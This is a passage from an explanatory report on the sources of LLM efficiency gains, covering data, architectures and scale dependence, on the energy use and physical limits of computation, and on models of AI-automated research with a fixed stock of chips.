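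| Benchmark | Total yearly fall in price | Margins | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold |

The three factors multiply to give the total. The algorithmic factor is close to threefold on both tests, but the 90% intervals are wide, about 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. The estimate also depends on restricting the sample to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the fall in hardware costs and leaves no algorithmic gain. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers prioritize other things, such as speed, over achieving a benchmark score as cheaply as possible.

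The rate also varies with the level of capability. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Distillation may explain part of this, because small models improve as the large models they learn from improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, argues that distillation is the main reason for the threefold yearly gain in inference.

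Over the same period, the price of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though a user satisfied with last year's capability could pay a fifth or a tenth as much for it. Frontier models are larger and reason for longer, which more than cancelled out the lower price per token. Higher spending also explains part of the progress in scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant, improvement on GPQA slowed by about half among the best-value models, and improvement on the mathematics and software tests slowed by under 20%.

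### How much of the gain comes from better data

All these estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of that progress. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge quantities of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble benchmark tasks. Developers also spend heavily on data, and two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

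Millidge was arguing from experience in the field, without measurements, and suggested testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, with compute fixed, to see which change helps more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment of this kind. The experimenters trained small models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so they seem to overlap.

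This is the most direct support for Millidge's view, but the largest runs used 10^19 operations, several hundred thousand times fewer than DeepSeek used for a leading open-weight model in 2025. Data quality may matter less in large models, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text, and strict filtering may leave too little to train them on. Much of the work on model design has gone into making very large training runs possible, and small runs cannot measure that benefit. Some improvements may also save more compute as training runs grow. The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset rich in scientific papers, code and legal documents, did worse than those trained on an older collection of web pages, probably because the test consisted mostly of simple English multiple-choice questions.

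Other evidence suggests that data does not explain all of the gain. The threefold estimate for 2012–2023 was based on how well models predict text, which training data resembling benchmark questions should not improve much. Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But when Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their analysis, the estimated yearly gain fell from 6-fold to 5-fold. The comparison is imperfect because developers often do not disclose which models they distilled. Ho concludes in the Epoch AI newsletter that data probably supplies most of the gain, but is not sure that the numbers are consistent with this.

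The cost of reproducing GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how the causes might combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019, and a project called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes, as a guess, a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to software tuned to the hardware. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The essay's author has never trained a language model, and the split between the causes is much less certain than the total.

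When developers train a model with distillation or synthetic data, estimates of its training compute usually leave out the compute used to train a larger model and generate its output, and so overstate the savings. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls quickly only after someone has trained the larger model.

If progress comes mainly from better data, automating AI research could speed it up considerably, since AI systems could test many ways of filtering and mixing data by training small models on the results. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web archive, and developers can gain only so much by selecting more carefully from a fixed stock of text. The experiment did not test whether synthetic data can extend that stock.

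## Whether efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a very large one. If the saving grows with the size of the run, then some of the progress researchers have attributed to better methods comes from larger runs, and progress would slow once runs stopped growing.

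### Constant and growing savings

A scale-independent innovation that halves the compute needed for a training run of 10^15 operations also halves it for a run of 10^25, so a developer can measure the gain on a small model. With a scale-dependent innovation, the efficiency gain grows with the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25.

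The difference lies in how steeply a model's loss falls as compute rises. Loss roughly follows

L = E + a·T^(−α)

where E is again the loss that no amount of compute removes. Let the old method have the constants a₁ and α₁ and the new one a₂ and α₂. If the new method uses T operations, the old one needs more by a factor of

gain = k·T^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

to reach the same loss, where k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, T drops out and the gain is the same at every size. If α₂ is 20% larger than α₁, each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain about 1.6-fold. In that case algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on T, and a developer who trains larger models will see A rise even if nobody has invented anything.

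### From LSTMs to Transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions that produced the gains in algorithmic efficiency, which the standard estimate puts at threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones. Most parts made little difference. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 5%.

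These savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes gave a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Reversing one change at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributes. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. In the original results, as Anson Ho describes them in the Epoch AI newsletter, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer at 10^15 operations and 26 times as much at 3×10^16. The Transformer's efficiency gain therefore grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In a later revision of the paper, the gain is 7.9-fold at about 10^15 operations, and the fitted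 exponents, 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, imply that it grows 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found in 2022 that model and dataset should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas, without training new models, to calculate the benefit of this change, which is close to zero at 10^20 operations and grows as compute increases.

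Extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, the revised results are:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The original version attributed 91% of the gain at the 2025 frontier, about 2×10^23 operations, to the same two changes. At 10^15 operations, the combined gain from all improvements is less than 100-fold, even after adding published estimates for better data and other improvements that its experiments did not cover.

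Forethought uses the original figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without larger training runs. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but it would have risen 155-fold, or about 7 doublings instead of 14, if every run had been held at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so the other inventions would have added little.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network is used for each word. Although the series introduces no new method, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while the researchers assume that their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at a constant factor of two.

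Ho argues that growth models that attribute every rise in A to research overstate the returns to research if much of the rise came from scaling up a few old ideas. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers usually estimate how capability responds to better methods by measuring how it responds to compute, which works only if gains do not depend on scale.

### How far the result can be trusted

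The main weakness is the extrapolation. Ho points out that the experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 operations, and for LSTMs only to just under 10^17, while the conclusions concern runs of 10^23. Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the exponents into large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers well and have worked much less on scaling up LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

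The main omissions are data and post-training. Gundlach and colleagues took a rough estimate of a threefold gain from better datasets from the literature and left out post-training. Ho notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. The gain from better data might also depend on scale, either growing or shrinking as training runs get larger. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs but harmed large enough ones. Reinforcement learning, which produced today's reasoning models, probably works better at scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

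Evidence from larger runs supports the view that gains from at least one other invention depend on scale. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary ones grows as a power function of compute. Their formula predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 operations. They tested this by training a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters at a time and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better. This supports the predicted size of the gain, though a single pair of models can't confirm that the gain grows with compute. Still, Gundlach and colleagues had counted this invention as a constant twofold gain, so they may have understated scale dependence.

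Gains from better optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in scaling slope between two common optimisers, but *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a new one that saves about 40% of compute, with benefits that increase with scale.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of finished models, seems to suggest the opposite. It found the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. Progress shared by all developers accounted for only 7.5-fold, and the rest reflects methods particular to one developer or one model. The 8,000-fold figure therefore describes how little compute the most efficient models need, not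 the gain in a typical small run. At the frontier, the study attributes most progress to more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues would expect.

### The University of Chicago study

Before Gundlach and colleagues published their results, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorted well-known inventions by whether they need large amounts of compute. It took most of its estimates of compute savings from the papers that introduced each method. The compute-dependent methods included the Transformer, which cut compute by a factor of 20 to 50, mixture of experts (7 to 11) and sparse attention (5 to 7), which lets each word draw on only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent methods saved less. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, each saved a factor of about 1.7.

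They then tested some of these methods in two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means that the method wasted compute:

| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
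| Three independent methods together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress could continue with compute frozen, but that the most valuable inventions need scale. Their experiments only weakly support either claim. The compute-dependent methods became less harmful in the larger model, but never beat the baseline by the study's measure of gain. The methods classed as compute-independent lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size, which is also a kind of scale dependence. The results are also hard to reconcile, because both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the study's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The experiments did not test mixture of experts or compare the Transformer with older networks, so the case for the largest gains rests on the literature.

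### A model in which capability stalls

The extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, C = min(A, T)·T, shows how scale dependence could stop self-improvement. Once A exceeds T, developers have methods they can't use because their training runs are too small.

Suppose that A and T both start at 1, that A triples every year, and that T grows 4.5-fold a year for two years and then stops:

| Year | A | T | C if C = A·T | C if C = min(A, T)·T |
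|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 20.25 | 182 | 182 |
| 3 | 27 | 20.25 | 547 | 410 |
| 4 | 81 | 20.25 | 1,640 | 410 |
| 5 | 243 | 20.25 | 4,921 | 410 |

For the first two years the formulas agree, so researchers could not distinguish them using data from a period of rapid compute growth. After T stops growing, A overtakes it within about nine months, and capability stalls at T², or 410. If automated researchers made A rise a thousand times faster, capability would only reach the same ceiling sooner. The nine months depend on the starting values, and progress would have lasted longer if A had started further below T.

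The compute needed to reach a fixed capability also stops falling. In year 2, reaching a capability of 182 takes 20.25 units of compute. With the methods of year 3, A·T reaches 182 with only 6.75 units, but a run that small cannot make full use of those methods. The developer needs 13.5 units, the square root of 182. That is a third less than in year 2, and no later invention lowers it further.

Further progress at the frontier then requires compute to keep growing. It can grow more slowly than capability as measured by C, since a hundredfold rise in C takes a tenfold rise in T. But if useful capability rises only with the square root of C, compute has to grow as fast as useful capability.

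The experiments do not support such a strict limit. Scale-dependent methods can improve the efficiency of a run of fixed size when developers first adopt them, and the Transformer already gave about a sixfold gain at 10^15 operations. Frontier runs are now so much larger that a new scale-dependent method might bring gains immediately. Forethought argues that scale dependence could therefore move forecasts in either direction. Past progress at constant compute was slower than it seemed, which suggests slower progress if compute stops growing. But very large runs may also make methods worthwhile that nobody could have used before, and past rates of progress are a poor guide to how many such methods exist.

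### Whether scarcity would redirect research

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the evidence. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because growing compute made those methods worth finding. A developer short of compute has little reason to look for a method that works only in runs larger than it can carry out, and could not test one anyway. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might concentrate on getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

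Directed technical change is the idea, which goes back to John Hicks in the 1930s, that scarcity influences what people invent. If energy makes up 4% of a firm's costs, an invention that cuts energy use by 1% saves the firm 0.04% of its costs. If the price of energy rises until it makes up 10%, the same invention saves 0.1%, two and a half times as much relative to the firm's costs. Firms therefore move research towards saving energy and away from saving labour or capital.

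The best-studied precedent is the oil crises of the 1970s. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, estimated from US data that energy and the other inputs, capital and labour, can hardly replace each other in the short run. In a working-paper version, Hassler and colleagues call the elasticity of substitution "near Leontief", which means that output is close to

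Y = min(A_X·X, A_E·E)

where X is capital and labour combined, E is energy, and A_X and A_E are the efficiencies with which the economy uses them. If energy is the scarce input, more machines add nothing, much as better methods add nothing in min(A, T)·T once A exceeds T. But A_E can change. Hassler and colleagues found that energy-saving progress took off when the oil shocks hit, and that this made energy much easier to replace in the long run than in the short run.

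The precedent also has limits. In *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), the same three economists found that over the medium run, progress in saving energy tended to be fast when progress in saving capital and labour was slow. Redirecting research towards energy seems to have slowed progress on the other two. In the global model of Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), resource use keeps rising even though innovation makes it more efficient.

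For AI, the reply amounts to adding a second kind of efficiency to the formula. Let B be the efficiency of methods that work equally well in runs of any size. Capability is then C = min(A, T)·B·T. Once A exceeds T, raising A further adds nothing to capability, while a 1% rise in B still adds 1%, so all research should move to B. Capability can then grow with T fixed, but only as fast as researchers can raise B. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Gundlach and colleagues as evidence of past gains of about 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold, capability in the example would rise from 410 to 615 in the first year after the stall, whereas it would triple if C were A·T. The rate could be higher if more researchers worked on small runs, or lower if the easy improvements are gone.

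### What would test the reply

Developers short of compute offer a partial test of whether efficiency gains depend on larger training runs. US export controls limited the supply of advanced chips to the Chinese company DeepSeek. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for a Llama model that did no better. Scarcity may well have encouraged those savings. But Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations, including its mixture-of-experts design, were compute-dependent. The company found ways to make better use of a moderately large run, not methods that work at any size. It was also competing with laboratories whose compute was still growing, so its incentives differed from those it would face if compute stopped growing everywhere.

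Progress on small models gives the reply more support. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is well above 1.5-fold, although a GPT-2-sized run is much larger than the ones Gundlach and colleagues trained. The figure also does not show whether researchers found the methods behind this fall by working on small models or borrowed them from large ones.

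A better test would measure efficiency at several scales over time, with more data than Ho and colleagues had. If directed technical change works in AI as it did for energy, efficiency gains in training runs of a fixed size should speed up after compute becomes scarce, especially at the developers with the least compute. If gains at every fixed size slow down when the largest runs stop growing, the argument from directed technical change is probably wrong.

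Laboratories could also test this dependence directly by having research teams or AI agents improve a training run of fixed size while comparable teams work on methods for larger runs. To show that gains don't depend on larger runs, the fixed-size teams would need to keep finding improvements for a long time, because a short burst could come from easy improvements that nobody had a reason to look for before.

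## Electricity per computation and its physical limits

Better methods reduce the number of operations that a given capability takes. Energy use also depends on how many operations a data centre gets from each joule of electricity. For a trained model, the two combine as follows:

energy per task = overhead × (operations per token × tokens per task) / (peak operations per joule × share of capacity used)

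Overhead is the data centre's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the AI chips. The formula slightly overstates how much electricity poorly used chips consume, because an idle chip draws less power than a busy one.

### From the power line to the finished task

| Step | What mainly determines it | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power conversion | buildings and equipment | almost flat, after earlier savings |
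| Operations per joule | chip hardware and number formats | rising |
| Share of chip capacity used | software, helped by faster memory and links | rising |
| Operations per token | model design | falling for a fixed capability |
| Tokens per task | model behaviour and what users ask for | rising |

The standard measure of cooling and power losses is power usage effectiveness (PUE). *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) defines it as a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google's average is 1.09, so these losses add only 9% to the energy its computing equipment uses. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) notes that PUE at the largest data centres has levelled off at about 1.1.

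Servers also use power for ordinary processors, memory and networking. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplies the AI chips' power by 1.74 to cover this equipment, and then by a PUE of 1.2, which gives an estimated 2.09 watts of data centre power for every watt that reaches a chip. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the chips use about 40% of a data centre's power, which would raise the figure to 2.5 watts.

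AI chips have steadily become more energy-efficient. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) reports that Nvidia's H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule and Meta's MTIA up to 2.1 trillion. Epoch AI found a slower gain of 26% a year across a broader set of chips. Newer data on whole data centres fit the 40% rate. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power capacity has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt has grown about 40% a year.

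Some past gains came from lower precision, which means storing numbers in fewer bits. Epoch AI estimates that over the last ten years, more efficient hardware cut the power needed for a given rate of training computation 12-fold, and lower precision cut it another 8-fold. Lower precision requires chips that support the shorter formats and training methods that tolerate the rounding. Further gains are limited because a developer who already uses 4-bit numbers can halve their length only twice more.

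Training clusters achieve 45–55% of their chips' maximum rated speed, according to *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026). Chips lose time waiting for data or for other chips. Morrison and colleagues found that in part of the reinforcement learning they measured, the chips that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for other chips to generate answers for it to learn from. Better scheduling and better hardware can each recover some of this time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run agents, measured by an index that includes memory and links between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

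Together, these factors roughly quadruple the electricity that a large training run would use at peak chip efficiency. Recent frontier models take around 10^26 operations to train (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). At the H100's peak efficiency, that would use 20 gigawatt-hours. Using only half of the chips' capacity would raise the total to 40 gigawatt-hours, and an overhead factor of 2.09 would raise it to 83.

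Once a model is trained, the number of operations per token depends mostly on its size. Mixture-of-experts designs and distillation reduce this number, while developers' preference for larger frontier models raises it. Tokens per task have risen as reasoning models and agents have spread.

### The power of frontier training runs

Epoch AI estimates that training drew 4.8 megawatts for GPT-3 in 2020, 19 megawatts for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 110 megawatts for xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025. Training power for frontier models has grown 2.1-fold a year since 2010 (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.2), while training compute has grown about fourfold a year.

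The record power draw for a training run has barely risen since Grok 3. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a dashboard based on Epoch AI's data, still showed just over 100 megawatts in August 2026, while the earlier trend would have reached about 330. The gap may be due more to missing estimates for newer models than to a real pause. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

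Power has grown more slowly than energy because training runs have become longer. The fourfold increase in their length accounts for part of the ten-year saving in power, but it doesn't reduce the energy used. The 12-fold and 8-fold gains together cut the energy needed for a given amount of compute 96-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew fourfold a year, energy per frontier run therefore still grew about 2.5-fold a year.

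The final training run uses only part of the energy needed to develop a model. For Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of chip hours.

### Google's 33-fold fall in energy per prompt

The most detailed public figures for everyday use come from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, and ordinary processors and memory used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for surges in traffic and data-centre overhead used about 0.02 each.

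The figure covers only text and excludes model training, data storage, networks outside Google's control and users' own devices. Estimates depend heavily on what is counted. Counting only active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Ostrovsky estimates about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

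Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 32, so new chips and better cooling explain almost none of that year's fall.

Google's models and its users' prompts both changed during the year, so the 33-fold fall does not measure the change in energy needed for a fixed level of capability. The fall is also in the median, which Google uses because it says a few very demanding prompts distort the mean. Google calculates each model's average energy per prompt, ranks the models by that average, and reports the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. If a small model answered 60% of prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each and a large one answered the rest at 5 watt-hours each, the median would be 0.24 and the mean 2.1. If the small model's share rose from 40% to 60%, the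 median would drop from 5 to 0.24 even if neither model had become more efficient.

Google's starting point was also high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours per prompt implies nearly 8 in May 2024, compared with about 3 in a well-known 2023 estimate for ChatGPT. Some of the gain may therefore have been a one-off correction. Still, rapid falls do not seem unique to Google. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to Enlit World's summary of the agency's 2026 report.

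### Reasoning and agents

Long reasoning can use up these savings. Morrison and colleagues compared two versions of the larger Olmo 3 model, one that reasons at length and one that simply follows instructions. Post-training took 98,464 kilowatt-hours for the reasoning version and 5,659 for the other, a 17-fold difference. Generating practice answers for reinforcement learning took 87% of the reasoning version's energy, and these answers averaged over 10,000 tokens each.

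This is energy for development, so the factor of 17 does not apply to a user's request. But generating practice answers is the same process as running the model for users, so the energy it used gives a rough estimate for a request. Dividing that energy by the 18.7 billion tokens used in training gives 0.0046 watt-hours per token, or 46 watt-hours for a 10,000-token answer, about as much as 190 median Gemini prompts. This estimate is too high if the developers discarded many of the answers they generated. With the mid-range figure that Litowitz and colleagues use, 0.0005 watt-hours per token, the same answer takes 5 watt-hours, or about 20 Gemini prompts.

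Agents can use more energy than a simple text query, since they may call a model separately to plan, search and check their work. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. Measurements are scarce, and *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored. Model size does not reliably predict how much energy an agent uses. In tests of coding agents, *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that one model with 7 billion parameters used 0.088 kilowatt-hours on average and another of the same size used 0.569, or 6.4 times as much.

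Energy per request can rise even as the energy needed for the same result falls. If energy per task kept falling tenfold a year, the 46-watt-hour answer would take less than half a watt-hour two years later. By then users might be asking for much longer work, which is one reason total electricity demand can still rise.

### How much further efficiency can go

Eliminating the electricity used by cooling, power conversion and all the equipment around the chips would cut energy per operation only 2.1-fold from the level that Morrison and colleagues assume. Running training chips at 100% of capacity instead of 50% would at most double efficiency again. Each gain is available only once and equals about two years of progress in chips.

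For the chips themselves, the best-known floor is Landauer's limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost entropy must pass to the surroundings as heat. At room temperature the minimum is 2.87×10^−21 joules per bit. The limit applies to irreversible computation, in which the inputs cannot be recovered from the outputs. Today's chips work this way. A computer that never erased information could in principle use less energy.

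Modern logic gates use about a thousand to a million times the minimum energy each time they switch, according to Litowitz and colleagues. The H100 is rated at 7×10^−13 joules per operation, which is 250 million times the minimum for one bit, but a 16-bit operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the H100 uses 250,000 times the minimum, which is within that range.

Litowitz and colleagues also calculate a much lower minimum energy for a whole token. They treat a token as 12 bits of information, which would take at least 3.4×10^−20 joules to erase, and compare this with about 1.8 joules per token today, which is 5×10^19 times as much. Better chips alone could not close this gap, because a model performs up to about a trillion operations per token and software would have to eliminate nearly all of them.

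The time until a steady trend meets a ceiling is

years = ln(remaining gain) / ln(yearly gain)

For the two measured rates of improvement in chips, this gives:

| Ceiling | Remaining gain | Years at 1.26-fold a year | Years at 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit for logic gates, smallest gap | 1,000-fold | 30 | 21 |
| Landauer's limit for logic gates, largest gap | 1,000,000-fold | 60 | 41 |
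| Landauer's limit for a 12-bit token | 5×10^19-fold | 196 | 135 |

Faster trends would reach these floors much sooner. Energy per token would reach even the last of them in 20 years if it fell tenfold each year, or in 13 years if it fell 33-fold each year, so rates like these must be temporary.

Wiesner and colleagues argue that hardware efficiency is already approaching physical limits. The figures support this for cooling and power conversion. But chips are still far enough from Landauer's limit to allow decades of improvement, and data-centre records up to 2026 show no slowdown. Practical limits could still come much earlier, because reliable circuits need signals well above thermal noise and engineers must remove heat from densely packed chips.

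### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. However efficient the chips become, this puts a ceiling on total energy use. Earth can radiate extra heat into space only by becoming warmer, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when waste heat would bring the surface to 100 °C. That would take about 22,000 times the world's current energy use, and the natural logarithm of 22,000 is 10, so

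years = 10 / growth rate

World energy use would reach the heat ceiling in 333 years if it grew 3% a year, and in 67 years at 15%. Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% rate from the recent growth of data-centre electricity use and apply it to all the world's energy use. If only data centres grew at 15%, starting from the 415 terawatt-hours they used in 2024, they would take about 107 years to produce that much heat.

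Harmful warming would begin much earlier. By the same physics, waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs would warm the surface by roughly 0.7 °C, before climate feedbacks. That much heat is about 60 times current world energy use, a level that would be reached in 137 years at 3% growth and in 27 years at 15%. Solar power would add less heat, because much of the sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway. But even all the sunlight reaching the planet is only about 8,600 times current energy use, and 15% growth would reach that level in 60 years.

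If energy use stopped growing at any of these levels, computation could grow only as fast as operations per joule. At the current rate of 1.4-fold a year, computation would still increase about 29-fold in a decade.

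## Self-improvement with a fixed stock of chips

If AI systems took over the search for better methods while the number of chips stayed fixed, electricity use would stay roughly constant too. Any gain in capability would then come without extra compute or energy.

### The condition for accelerating growth

In the Jones equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), L is the number of researchers. Suppose that all of them are AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips K. If a better method halves the operations each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. The number of researchers is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency, L = K·A, and substituting this gives

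dA/dt = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ K^λ A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds one. If r equals one, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate, and if r is below one, growth slows.

The threshold is at one because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling takes two papers, so a single researcher finishes it in two months, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down.

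In the equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the times form a geometric series that sums to 6/(1 − 0.933) months, so the model reaches a singularity after about 7.5 years. With β at 0.72 instead, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 9% longer than the last.

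| Rise in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000-fold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| Infinite | 7.5 years | never | never |

Even with r at 0.83, efficiency rises 1,000-fold in 7.5 years with no new chips. Capability can therefore outgrow compute and energy without self-sustaining acceleration. The value of r determines how quickly the gap between capability and these inputs widens, though the three cases are hard to tell apart for the first year or two.

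A larger stock of chips speeds up all three cases equally. Doubling K would make research 1.5 times as fast and bring the singularity forward from 7.5 years to 4.9, but it would not change whether growth accelerates.

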